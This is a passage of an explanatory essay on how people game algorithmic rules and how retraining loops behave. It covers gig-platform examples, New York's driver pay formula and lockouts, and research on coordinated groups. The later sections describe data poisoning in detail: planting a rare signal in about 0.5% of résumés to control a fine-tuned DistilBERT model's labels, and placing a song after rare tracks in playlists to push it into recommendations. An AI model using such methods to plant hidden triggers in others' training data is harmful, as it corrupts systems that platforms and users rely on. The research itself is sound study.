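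Strategic classification also assumes that the institution moves first. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the same is true of the search for a performatively optimal model, the one with the lowest loss once people's reactions to it are counted. The Kenya experiment followed this order by design, since each rule stayed the same for a week. Colombia kept its formula for about nine years, which gave officials more than enough time to learn it.

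Platforms can change their rules much faster. Uber capped the surge at Reagan within weeks of the news reports, and Amazon seems to have changed its dispatch rule within days of the report about phones in trees. Workers who expect this have a reason to hold back. Suppose couriers accept hundreds of bad orders to reach a status tier, and DoorDash then raises the requirement because too many have reached it. One courier has too little influence on the requirement to worry about this, but an organised group might be wise to stay below it.

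The designer also has to resist changing the rule. Björkegren and colleagues point out that fitting a standard model to data collected under their robust rule could produce a different rule, which would look more accurate on the existing data but do worse once people adapted to it. A platform that retrains its models automatically could replace a robust rule in this way without anyone deciding to.

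### Jumps, unstable thresholds and the burden on good workers

In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) object to the standard model of how people respond, which Hardt had helped to create. As part of their case, they prove that unless nobody reacts, best responses to a yes-or-no rule always produce a jump in the data, like the gap below the couriers' threshold of 80 and the spike at 80.

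The usual refinements don't remove the gap. Differences in costs between people affect who tries to reach the threshold, but not where they stop. If people only roughly maximise their gain, some will go past the threshold, but nobody will stop short of it, because the effort would earn them nothing.

Jagadeesan and colleagues give several examples of real scores without such a gap. In US credit data from 2003, the distribution of scores is smooth at 620, then a common cut-off for the best loan rates. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, and restaurants can post fake reviews, yet the distribution of ratings has no significant jump at the rounding points. Neither example is conclusive. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders use different cut-offs and look at more than the score, which could blur any jump at 620. The Yelp ratings would also look smooth if few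 restaurants faked reviews.

Until New York reformed the grading of its high school exams in 2012, marks clustered just above the pass line because teachers were raising borderline pupils' marks. The clustering disappeared after the reforms took away most of the teachers' opportunity to do this. Pupils still wanted to pass and knew the pass mark, but they couldn't aim for it so precisely. In New York, as in Colombia, the clustering came from people who could see a score and alter the record. The standard model seems to describe these insiders better than the people they were scoring.

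The other two objections concern what happens if a designer relies on the model. Suppose most couriers who naturally score above 80 do good work, most of those below don't, and anyone will raise their score by up to five points to reach a threshold. A threshold of 85 is then performatively stable, meaning it is the best fit to the data its own use produces. Everyone who started between 80 and 85 has moved up to 85, and the couriers still below 85 mostly do poor work, so the platform has no reason to change the threshold.

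Now suppose that one courier in ten never reacts. Some couriers then stay between 80 and 85, and the platform can see from its data that most of them do good work, so it has a reason to lower the threshold to 80. But if it does, couriers who started between 75 and 80 climb to 80. Most of them do poor work, so the platform then has a reason to raise the threshold. Wherever it sets the threshold, its data will show a better place for it. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this happens however few people fail to react, provided they are a random selection. If there are very few of them, the platform gains little by moving the threshold and might reasonably leave it alone, but a system that always retrains to the best fit will keep moving it.

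The remaining objection concerns social burden, the average effort that people who deserve acceptance would need to get it. If raising a score by one point takes $2 worth of effort, a good courier with a natural score of 82 needs $6 worth to pass a threshold of 85 and none to pass a threshold of 80. The measure also counts people who decide the effort isn't worth it. At a threshold of 85, a good courier with a natural score of 75 enters the average at $20, even if acceptance is worth only $10 and the courier never tries.

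Jagadeesan and colleagues compare the standard model with many others in which nobody puts in more effort than acceptance is worth and nobody loses acceptance when the threshold is lowered. Under mild further conditions, the standard model gives the highest optimal threshold and therefore the greatest burden. A designer who expects every courier up to five points below the threshold to raise their score enough to pass must set it five points higher to keep them out. If many of them won't try, or will fall short, the higher threshold mostly shuts out good couriers.

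They argue that a designer with several plausible models shouldn't pick the one that is hardest on people. This is a weak reason to doubt the standard model, since an assumption can have unpleasant consequences and still be true. The argument is more persuasive alongside the Kenya results, in which people who knew the rule did much less damage than the best-response forecast. If people respond as they did in Kenya, a designer who plans for perfect gaming would lose accuracy and burden good workers.

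### Aiming at a blurred threshold

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model they call noisy response. Each person still weighs the gain against the cost but aims at a slightly wrong threshold. If the real threshold is θ, a person with features x picks the x′ that maximises

γ f(x′; θ + η) − c(x, x′).

Here γ is the value of acceptance, f is 1 if x′ meets the threshold the person has in mind and 0 if it doesn't, and η is that person's error. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and its width, σ, measures how imprecise people are. If a courier is at 77, the real threshold is 80, acceptance is worth $10 and each point costs $2, the outcome depends on the courier's error.

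| Threshold the courier aims at | What the courier does | Effort spent | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | Nothing, since 77 seems to be enough | $0 | No |
| 78 | Climbs to 78 | $2 | No |
| 80 | Climbs to 80 | $6 | Yes |
| 81 | Climbs to 81 | $8 | Yes |
| 83 | Nothing, since it would cost $12 | $0 | No |

Across many couriers, these errors fill in the gap below 80 and turn the spike into a broad hump, so the data change gradually when the threshold moves. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that moving the threshold by some number of points changes the distribution by at most that number divided by 2σ, where σ is the typical size of the errors. If σ is five points, a one-point move changes at most a tenth of the distribution. They also prove that there is always a threshold that the platform has no reason to adjust slightly, even if some people never react. In their simulations, the optimal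 threshold and the social burden both fall as people become less precise. As σ shrinks to zero, the model becomes the standard one.

Noisy response better describes most people who face a score. It allows for the smooth distribution of exam marks in New York after the reforms, and for people who spend effort and still miss the threshold. The Kenya experiment supports it less directly than Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest. They cite it, in an earlier version, as showing that people overshoot and undershoot the decision boundary. But pay in Nairobi rose steadily with the prediction, so there was no decision boundary. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that responses to a known rule vary a great deal.

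Björkegren and colleagues also explain this variation differently. In their model, people know the rule but differ in how easily they can change their behaviour, whereas in noisy response they differ in where they aim. The difference matters to a platform because explaining the rule more clearly would reduce mistakes about the threshold but wouldn't help a courier who can't afford to accept bad orders. The experiment wasn't designed to separate the two explanations, and both probably play a part.

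Noisy response also assumes that people are right on average and make mistakes independently. Participants who didn't know the pay rates don't seem to have been right on average, since most of their changes went the wrong way. Drivers who read the same forum can pick up the same false belief, and their errors then add up instead of cancelling out. The model also does little to explain the behavior of officials who know the formula and control the records, or of drivers who agree on a plan.

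Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that an institution could estimate σ by asking people what they think the rule is, without trying out different rules on them. Such a survey would miss much of the problem when the threshold is published. DoorDash couriers in New York can look up the 85% acceptance rate that Gold status requires, and may still end up at 83% after declining a run of orders that were too far away.

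DoorDash could compare the two models by counting the couriers at each score near a tier boundary. A gap just below the boundary would favour exact best responses, and a broad hump around it would favour noisy ones. But a hump in acceptance rates wouldn't be conclusive. The rate covers only the last 100 offers, so even a courier who aims for exactly 85% will keep drifting slightly above and below it.

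## Whether the feedback loops settle down

A courier who hovers around an 85% threshold is responding to a fixed rule. But a platform's prices, models and formulas also change in response to what workers do, so each side can keep adjusting to the other. Whether this process settles down depends on which part of the system is changing and how strongly people react to it.

### Three loops

The surge pricing formula stays fixed, but prices change within minutes because each price affects how many riders and free drivers the software counts next. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a ride-hailing simulation with language models as drivers, includes a similar rule. Each period, the platform measures the share of a zone's previous requests that drivers there could not cover. Drivers who rejected a request don't count as supply, so refusals alone can increase the measured shortage.

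Retraining takes longer. The platform keeps the form of a model, such as one that predicts whether a courier will be late, and refits its parameters to newer data. Uber probably does this with its matching models, which learn from trip records.

Engineers can also change the form of the rule, as Uber did when it capped the surge at Reagan National and Amazon apparently did to counter the phones in trees. They make these changes at irregular times, often because somebody has noticed a problem.

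The central theorem of performative prediction is about retraining, so it has little to do with surge pricing, which works more like a thermostat than a forecast. But parts of the theory carry over. A surge rule that adds $1 for each missing driver will bring a different number of drivers onto the road than one that adds $2, so it makes sense to speak of a distribution map with the rule's settings as θ.

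If drivers' reactions change smoothly with the price, some surge price brings out just enough drivers to justify it. This follows from the argument that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used to show that a public forecast can come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a drawing of a square, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. Any curve drawn from the left edge to the right without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

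The software may not find this price, though. If drivers need 15 minutes to arrive and the price changes every two minutes, the price can keep rising after enough drivers have set out, then collapse when they arrive together.

The results about fitting a model don't apply to a surge formula. Fitting a model means minimising a loss, a penalty for wrong predictions, and a surge formula has no loss to minimise, so it can't be performatively stable in the theory's sense. The theory does apply directly to the market forecasts that Uber feeds into surge pricing, because those are predictions.

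### A forecast of available drivers

Suppose a platform publishes a forecast, θ, of how many drivers will be available on Friday night. Drivers stay at home when they expect many others to work, so a higher forecast brings out fewer drivers. The loss is (y − θ)², where y is the number who turn up. The forecast that best fits last Friday's data is last Friday's turnout, so retraining means publishing that number for the next Friday.

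| Forecast | If 100 − 0.5θ drivers turn up | If 100 − 1.2θ drivers turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 |
| After 1 update | 75 | 40 |
| After 2 updates | 62.5 | 52 |
| After 3 updates | 68.75 | 37.6 |
| After 4 updates | 65.6 | 54.9 |
| Forecast that would come true | 66.7 | 45.5 |

With the weaker response, the forecast alternates above and below 66.7, and each update halves its distance from that value. With the stronger response, the distance from 45.5 grows by 20% with each update. After twelve updates the forecast is 86 and no drivers turn up. From then on the platform alternates between a forecast of 0, when all 100 drivers turn up, and a forecast of 100, when none do. A forecast that would come true exists in both cases, but retraining leads to it only with the weaker response.

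### The retraining theorem

Perdomo and colleagues worked out when retraining converges. They measure people's reactions by sensitivity, a bound on how far the data can move when the model moves by a given amount. A distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖.

The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two sets of parameters. W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance one would have to move the data to turn one distribution into the other. In the forecast example, raising θ by one changes the turnout by 0.5 or 1.2 drivers, so ε is 0.5 or 1.2.

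Two more numbers describe the loss. The curvature, γ, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss bends upwards around its minimum. The responsiveness, β, is an upper limit on how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change by one unit. The theorem states that if

ε < γ/β,

then retraining converges to a single performatively stable model from any starting point. Each retraining leaves at most a fraction εβ/γ of the remaining distance to that model.

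The proof compares what happens after the platform deploys two different models a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd. This changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd, and because the loss bends at a rate of at least γ, its minimum moves by at most βεd/γ. If εβ/γ is less than one, the two retrained models are therefore closer together than the original two. The same bound applies to a model and its successor, so each round of retraining changes the model less than the round before, and the models converge to a single point.

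For the squared loss, the slope is 2(θ − y), which changes by 2 when θ or y changes by 1. So γ and β are both 2, and the limit on ε is 1. The driver whose reaction strength is 0.5 is below this limit, and the driver whose reaction strength is 1.2 is above it.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of the assumptions is missing. For instance, if the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, its minimum is always at one end of the permitted range. A tiny change in the data can move the minimum to the other end, so retraining can jump back and forth forever even when people hardly react.

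The condition can be stricter than necessary. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that with squared loss, large changes in people's features need not destabilise retraining, provided the model is flexible enough to fit every kind of person separately and every kind still appears in the data. Retraining a dispatch model could then remain stable even if the model completely changed where couriers wait, as long as couriers at any given spot were as punctual as before. The result is harder to apply to gaming, because couriers who raise their acceptance rate to gain status change what can be inferred about a courier from a rate of 85%.

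### Stable and optimal models

A stable model, θ_PS, is the best fit to the data its own use produces:

θ_PS minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_PS).

Here z is a person's features and outcome, ℓ is the loss and E is the average. A performatively optimal model, θ_PO, has the lowest loss once people's reactions to it are counted:

θ_PO minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ).

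A platform can check whether its model is stable by refitting it to current data and seeing whether the fit improves. This doesn't show whether the model is optimal, because a different model could change how people behave, and the platform has no data on those reactions.

The two can differ even in a simple case, adapted from a coin-flip example in Perdomo and colleagues. Suppose that without any predictions, experienced couriers deliver on time 60% of the time and new ones 40%. Suppose also that predictions are partly self-fulfilling, perhaps because couriers with good predictions get easier jobs. For every point the prediction is above or below 50%, the true rate rises or falls by a fifth of a point.

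The stable predictions are 62.5% and 37.5%, and both match the true rates that result. The optimal predictions are 66.7% and 33.3%, but the true rates are then 63.3% and 36.7%. Although the optimal predictions exaggerate the difference between the two groups, they lower the average squared error from 0.2344 to 0.2333, because they also push the groups further apart, which makes each delivery slightly easier to predict. New couriers do a little worse than they would under the stable predictions.

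Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when people react only weakly to the model and the loss has enough curvature. But a stable model can still be useless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives examples of predictions that match the outcomes they produce but explain none of the variation in them.

### Calming an unstable loop

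A platform can make retraining converge by reacting less to each new set of data. Hardt adds a penalty, δθ², that discourages large predictions. In the forecast example with the stronger response, the update becomes

next forecast = (100 − 1.2θ) / (1 + δ).

With δ = 0.5, the penalty stops the forecast from swinging wildly. Each deviation is 0.8 times the size of the one before, so the forecast settles at 37. But about 56 drivers then turn up, so the forecast stays too low unless the platform corrects it. Hardt shows how to convert it into the accurate forecast of 45.5 if the platform knows how strongly drivers react.

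Using older data avoids this bias. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a wider range of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. If the platform in the example averages the last two turnouts, its forecasts are 50, 40, 46, 48.4, 43.4 and 44.9, and approach 45.5. However, the platform also reacts more slowly to real changes, such as a new train line that permanently reduces demand.

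### Memory, jumps and redesigns

The slowly rising ratings and the on-and-off group log-offs contradict the theorem's assumption that the distribution map has no memory. Hardt shows that part of the theorem still holds if reactions vary over time but always stay below the limit. The choice of starting model eventually stops mattering, although the model may never settle.

If drivers' behaviour changes in a regular cycle, the model's forecasts end up in a cycle too, and they may be poor. Suppose ordinary weeks alternate with weeks that have a big football match. If the platform forecasts θ drivers, 100 − 0.5θ turn up in an ordinary week and 140 − 0.5θ in a match week. A platform that ignores football and uses each week's turnout as the next week's forecast ends up forecasting 40 drivers for match weeks, when 120 come, and 120 for ordinary weeks, when 40 come. It could fix this by including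 the fixture list in the model. Rumours on a drivers' forum can also change turnout, but the platform has no schedule for them.

The theorem also assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in behaviour. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the requirement of weak, smooth reactions "patently false in practice". Their main reason is that people often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. For example, doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above a certain level.

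Suppose all 100 drivers come out if the forecast is for fewer than 60 drivers, and none do otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 100. The previous section described the same problem with a status threshold that moved whenever the platform refitted it.

Real drivers differ, so their total response to a forecast is smoother than any one driver's. Suppose each of 100 drivers comes out only when the forecast θ is below a personal limit. If these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 200, 100 − 0.5θ drivers turn up. If they are spread evenly between 0 and about 83, 100 − 1.2θ turn up. The feedback therefore gets stronger as drivers become more alike, and a forum that teaches everybody the same rule of thumb could stop a loop from settling.

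Above the theorem's limit, a stable model may exist but be very hard to find. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that the search is PPAD-hard, which computer scientists take as a sign that no fast general method exists. They avoid this problem by letting the platform pick at random from a mixture of models. If the loss is convex, some mixture is stable however people react, meaning that no single model would fit the combined data better.

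If all the drivers have a limit of 60, the platform could forecast slightly under 60 on six Fridays out of ten and exactly 60 on the rest. On average 60 drivers would turn up, and no single forecast would fit noticeably better. But either all the drivers or none of them would still turn up each Friday, so this kind of stability is little help to riders.

Finding the mixture also takes time. In the worst case, the number of models a platform has to deploy grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Farina and Perdomo's method comes close to this minimum, but a model with 1,000 parameters could still need thousands of deployments. They suggest that a large social media platform might manage a few dozen a year.

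Finally, the theorem assumes that the form of the model stays fixed. When Uber replaced multiplied surge with added surge, it adopted a different kind of rule rather than a nearby value of θ, so drivers' past reactions to multipliers were an uncertain guide to what they would do. Frequent redesigns can also interrupt a loop that would otherwise settle. If each retraining halves the remaining distance to the stable model, four rounds remove more than 90% of the original distance. If each removes only a tenth of what remains, this takes 22 rounds, or nearly two years of monthly updates.

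### New York's pay formula

New York City's minimum pay rules for Uber and Lyft drivers are a public example of a formula updated with data the companies could influence. The formula used one year's measurements to set the next year's pay, much like a model retrained on recent data, though it isn't a machine-learning model.

Since 2019 New York City has set a minimum rate of pay for drivers per mile and per minute with a passenger. To cover the time drivers spend waiting and driving to pick-ups, it divides these rates by the utilisation rate, the share of drivers' logged-in time spent carrying passengers. In an example from the Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), drivers log in for two million hours and carry passengers for one million. The utilisation rate is 50%, so a trip worth $20 before the adjustment pays $40.

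The commission wanted to give the companies a reason to keep drivers busy. A report it commissioned in 2018 predicted that they would take on fewer new drivers and offer more shared rides. Instead, the companies kept adding drivers, and shared rides fell by about 95%.

The formula began with a utilisation rate of 58%. Under the commission's later rule for updating it, officials calculated the previous year's actual rate each January. The formula kept using 58% unless the actual rate was below 53%, in which case it used the actual rate for a year from March. The minimum pay for a trip worth $20 before the adjustment was therefore $34.48 after a year at 53%, but $37.81, almost 10% more, after a year at 52.9%.

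According to *Testimony of Chair and Commissioner David Do* (2025), the commission left this gap so that the companies wouldn't shut drivers out over small fluctuations. But when the rate began to fall below 53% in 2024, Uber and Lyft shut drivers out to raise it. If drivers spend 52 of every 100 logged-in hours with passengers, shutting them out for two of the idle hours raises the rate to 53.1% without any extra trips.

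Bloomberg Law's *Uber Locks Out New York Drivers Mid-Shift to Lower Minimum Pay* (2024) reported that the 2024 lockouts began in May and that some drivers said their income fell by as much as half. Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance* says Uber started them and Lyft followed. According to the commission, such a "race to the bottom" happens because drivers locked out of one app flood the other, which then has even more idle time to cut. Bloomberg Law's *Uber and Lyft Strike NYC Deal to Scale Back Driver Lockouts* (2024) describes a July deal in which the companies promised to reduce the lockouts.

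The lockouts continued, however. In three weeks from mid-August, Bloomberg reporters collected over 7,300 screenshots from nearly 900 drivers, about 1% of the city's registered drivers. They also recorded surge prices at 83 addresses every ten minutes, according to GIJN's *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies’ Labor Lockouts*, an account by one of the reporters. Uber said that under the pay rule it had to choose between "restricting access at times of low demand, or kicking drivers off Uber altogether". But the reporters found more than 430 lockouts near surge zones, where there were too few drivers.

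Surge prices rose after nearly half of these lockouts. That is weak evidence that the lockouts raised fares, because surge prices go up and down all the time. Drivers chose whether to send in screenshots, so the data can't show what share of all drivers the companies locked out. The screenshots do show that the lockouts weren't limited to quiet periods. Whatever the companies intended, a lockout near a surge zone reduces the supply of drivers, just as the drivers' own log-offs did at Reagan.

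In June 2025 the commission stopped updating the formula automatically. It fixed the utilisation rate for the per-minute part of pay at 53.3%, based on the last 12 months without lockouts. For the per-mile part, it used a separate rate of 68.5%, based on distance. Future changes will need a new rule and public comment. Companies must also give drivers 72 hours' notice before blocking them for a day. Once a driver has logged in, the company must normally let them keep using the app for 16 hours.

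By September 2025, utilisation for the year so far was 54.8%, according to the trade newsletter AutoMarketplace (2025). Under the old formula, a full year at that level would have put 58% back into the calculation and lowered pay per minute. Instead, the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026) announced a 3.36% increase in pay rates for March 2026, to match inflation, and left the utilisation rates unchanged.

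The rule did not end the lockouts, which Uber had already stopped in September 2024, but it may have prevented their return. Its effect on earnings is also hard to see. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026) puts drivers' median weekly earnings before expenses at roughly $1,100 to $1,400 over the previous year. These earnings are in line with earlier years, apart from a modest rise that the commission links to the pay increase.

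If the formula had dropped the jump at 53% but still updated to the measured rate every year, the companies would have had a reason to hide idle time at every level instead of mainly near 53%. Raising the measured rate from 54% to 55%, for example, would still have cut minimum pay by 1.8%. The fixed rate removes this incentive but can go out of date. If actual utilisation fell to 45%, the per-minute part of pay would cover only about 84% of the time it is supposed to cover, until the commission passed a new rule.

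Like the officials who filled in Colombia's poverty questionnaires, the companies knew the formula and controlled much of the data. The loop never settled by itself. It ended when the commission stopped using the measurements to set pay.

### What past data can show

To predict how workers will react to a new model, a platform needs to know the distribution map for a model it hasn't deployed. Years of records may not help. Suppose the platform's current model labels every courier with an acceptance rate below 70% as unreliable and sends them worse offers, and these couriers then refuse even more jobs. They may be refusing because they are pickier than other couriers or because the offers are worse. Everyone below 70% got the label and nobody above did, so the platform can't compare labeled and unlabeled couriers with the same acceptance rate.

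*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives a similar example with job training, which improves an unemployed person's chance of finding work. If someone gets a place on a course because they were forecast to stay unemployed, and they then find a job, the outcome doesn't show whether the forecast was wrong or the course worked.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when past data can separate these effects, assuming that predictions change outcomes but not people's features. A new model trained on past data can be wrong if it ignores the effect of predictions on outcomes. If each one-point change in a prediction moves the outcome by half a point, and the new model's predictions typically differ from the old model's by ten points, they will typically be off by about five points.

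They identify three conditions under which past data are enough, provided the platform has kept a record of its predictions:

- The predictions included some randomness, so similar people received different ones.
- The predictions came in steps, such as "reliable" and "unreliable". Couriers at 69% and 71% are then almost alike, and a jump in outcomes between them is probably due to the label.
- The model was more complicated than the real relationship between features and outcomes. If outcomes follow the model's unnecessary twists, the predictions must be influencing them.

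Comparing workers on either side of a threshold is risky on gig platforms, because couriers may work to get above it. The couriers at 71% could then include unusually many determined ones. Randomness is safer because workers can't position themselves to benefit from it.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, turn randomness into a test that a platform could run before training a model. It assigns each person a yes or no prediction by the toss of a coin, acts on it, and checks whether outcomes differ between the two groups. If the outcome occurs at rates a and b in the two groups, the number of people needed in each is about

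3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

The formula gives about 444 couriers per group if a good prediction raises on-time deliveries from 80% to 85%, and about 12,000 if it raises them only to 81%. Even these numbers are low, because with groups this size the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on data about loans, Kickstarter projects and medical patients, but they added the performative effects themselves. Their experiments therefore show when the test would work, not how common such effects are.

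A platform that is already retraining can instead estimate how strongly drivers react from the changes in its forecasts. In the earlier example, the forecast went from 50 to 40 to 52, changing by −10 and then by +12. Hardt shows that the ratio of these changes, −1.2, is the strength of the drivers' reaction, so the platform could move directly to the stable forecast of 45.5 after two updates. The calculation works only if nothing else changes in the meantime. If a concert had brought out ten extra drivers in the second week, the third forecast would have been 62 and the ratio −2.2.

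*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) also estimates the strength of feedback during retraining and allows for it when calculating margins of error. In the two practical settings it covers, the feedback was relatively mild and the correction made little difference to the margins. This is some evidence that retraining can be stable in practice. But the estimates describe small changes near a stable model, so they are little help in predicting what would happen after a redesign.

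Randomising predictions for individual workers can also mislead on gig platforms, because a courier who gets a better prediction may deliver more orders only because another courier gets fewer. That gain would vanish if everyone's prediction improved. A platform could avoid this problem by changing the model for a whole city at a time and comparing cities. Thousands of couriers in one city would then count as little more than a single observation, so the test would take much longer and miss smaller effects.

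## How small coordinated groups can move a learned model

When a platform retrains on its workers' data, the workers can influence the next model. One courier's records have little effect among millions, but a group can agree to change its records in the same way. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large such a group has to be. They call their approach a reversal of strategic classification, because here people anticipate how the platform will fit its model.

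### Planting a signal

In their model, a share α of the population joins the group. Before the platform trains on the data, each member adds an agreed signal to their features, such as an unusual formatting mark in a résumé. They also change their label to the one the group wants, such as "database administrator". The platform then trains on a mixture of records,

P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀,

where P* is the distribution of the members' altered records and P₀ is the distribution of ordinary ones. Success, S(α), is the share of people who would get the wanted label from the new model if they added the signal to their record.

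How well this works depends on ξ, the share of ordinary records that already contain the signal. In the version that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give in their survey, the platform finds the best possible classifier for the mixture, and

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) ξ.

The proof assumes an ideal classifier, which assigns each record the most common label among all records with the same features. Every altered record keeps some features of its own, so the signal comes in many versions, and the group wins any version in which its records outnumber the ordinary ones. In the versions it loses, there are at least as many ordinary records as group records. Ordinary records with the signal make up only (1 − α)ξ of all the data, so the group's records in those versions make up at most that much too. Since the group's records are a share α of the data, it can lose at most a fraction (1 − α)ξ/α of them.

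For a group of 1%, (1 − α)/α is 99. If 0.1% of ordinary records contain the signal, the group loses at most 9.9 percentage points and so succeeds at least 90% of the time. If 1% contain it, the group is guaranteed to succeed only 1% of the time.

| Ordinary records with the signal | Guaranteed success, group of 0.1% | Guaranteed success, group of 1% | Group size that guarantees 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
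| 0.01% | 90% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% | 1% |
| 1% | None | 1% | 9% |

Making the signal ten times rarer therefore helps about as much as recruiting ten times as many members, and is probably much easier.

A group can still succeed when the guarantee is weak. The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the ordinary people who already have the signal share one rival label. If their labels are mixed instead, and the wanted label is never more than ten percentage points behind the most common one, only that gap counts against the group. A group of 1% then again succeeds at least 90% of the time, even if 1% of ordinary records contain the signal. The guarantee also gets weaker if the classifier is less than ideal. Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of their analysis in 2024, but the correction doesn't affect the formula above.

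Workers can't always choose their own label. A courier decides where to wait, but DoorDash records whether the delivery was late. Hardt and colleagues therefore also consider members who add the signal only when their record already has the wanted label, and otherwise change nothing. Couriers might, for example, wait at an agreed spot only before deliveries they are sure to make on time. With an ideal classifier, the guarantee is then

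S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) ξ,

where p is the lowest chance of the wanted label for any set of features. If p is 10%, a group of 1% needs a signal that appears in only 0.01% of ordinary records to be sure of 91% success. That is ten times rarer than when members can change their labels.

Workers benefit from a label only if the platform acts on it. Suppose a freelancing site promotes workers its model labels as experts, and promotion brings in an extra $200 a month. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that the members' average gain is at least S(α) times the value of promotion, so with 90% success they gain an average of at least $180 a month. This assumes that the signal doesn't put clients off and that promotion keeps its value however many people get it. The second assumption is doubtful if the site has only a few places at the top of its search results. Anyone who learns the signal can also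 use it, so the free-riding that weakens #DeclineNow could occur here too.

### Fewer than 125 résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a large freelancing platform. They trained their own models, so the experiment shows what a group could do to such a model, not what anyone has done to the platform's. They further trained DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general English, on 25,000 of the résumés to predict up to ten IT skills for each person, and kept the other 4,783 for testing. The signal was a small dash, found nowhere else in the collection, inserted after every 20 words.

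When members changed both the text and the label, altering fewer than 125 résumés, or 0.5% of the training data, was enough to make the model give nearly any test résumé with the dashes the label they wanted.

Members who changed only the text had to do so in about a tenth of the résumés that already had the wanted label, or roughly 250 for database administrators, 500 for web developers and 1,250 for software developers, who made up half of the dataset. Even then, the model listed the wanted label but didn't reliably rank it first. The researchers suspected that p was too small, since few résumés that look like a web developer's have a different label. When they tested this by giving some of the training résumés random labels, which raises p, the text-only method became much better at controlling the first choice.

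The theorem is a good guide to which signals will work, but not to how many people a very rare signal needs. If no ordinary résumé contains the dash, ξ is zero, and the formula guarantees complete success even to one person. In the experiment, success rose with the size of the group, because a real model needs repeated examples to learn a pattern. Groups also did worse when the researchers trained the model for less time. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, argue more generally that any estimate of a group's influence must account for the learning algorithm.

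A platform that checks only its model's average accuracy could easily miss such a group. Altering 125 résumés out of 25,000 is a very small change by the average measure in the retraining theorem, yet it is enough to change the prediction for almost every résumé with the dashes. But a platform that knew about the dashes could delete them before training, and the group would have to find another signal.

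### A song in the right place

The résumé group's method works only for people who use the signal, but a group of music fans would want to change what everybody else hears. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested whether fans could promote a new song by adding it to their own playlists. The researchers took a model that the streaming service Deezer had published and deployed to all its users, and trained their own copy on a million playlists that US Spotify users had made between 2010 and 2017. As with the résumés, nobody tried the method on a live service.

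Given the start of a playlist, the model recommends only the highest-ranked songs to follow it, so a song that just misses the cut-off is not recommended at all. If fans add a song to their playlists at random positions, it may stay below the cut-off everywhere. The best method for small groups was to put the song directly after the least common song in each playlist. Nearly half of the tracks in the data appear only once, so there is little other evidence about what should follow them, and a single placement can be enough to get the new song recommended.

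| Playlists the fans changed | Test playlists that got the song, placed after a rare song | Test playlists that got the song, placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.46% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

With about 200 playlists, the fans got the song recommended about 23 times as often as expected from its share of the training data. The method's best result was 25 times, which is 40 times what an average song with the same number of appearances gets. Always putting the song in the same position, such as first or fourth, had almost no effect. The method's advantage over random placement shrank as the groups grew, so a large fan base gains a good deal just by agreeing on the song.

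To find the rare songs, fans need to know how often each song appears across the whole service. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner estimated this from the play counts that Spotify showed on its website in 2024, even though the playlists were at least seven years old. A group with 1% of the playlists still achieved over 85% of the full effect, and a group with 0.1% achieved about half.

Every new recommendation replaces another song. Fewer than 15% of the replaced songs were ones the listener would have wanted, even when the group controlled more than 3% of the playlists, and these losses were spread across popular and obscure songs. The damage to other musicians is therefore small when only one group does this. But the method isn't limited to struggling artists. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that stars, or one person with many playlists, could also use it.

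### What real groups have done

For their study of #DeclineNow, Sigg and colleagues searched forums, Facebook groups, news reports and academic papers and listed 30 real-world cases of algorithmic collective action, some of them outside gig work. In eight cases people only shared information, for example by rating the employers on a site for small online tasks. In 21 the participants followed a common strategy. The remaining case, about truck drivers and the devices that log their hours, combined shared information with joint action.

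Sigg and colleagues distinguish strategies that change training data from those that act on a system already in use. They don't label each case in their list by type, but their short descriptions allow a rough count of each type.

| What the group did | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a rule or process already in use | 8 | Surge log-offs, #DeclineNow, phones in trees, fans streaming 31-second silent tracks |
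| Sent coordinated activity to a ranking, map or monitoring system | 7 | Replaying a song to lift its ranking, running bots on the navigation app Waze |
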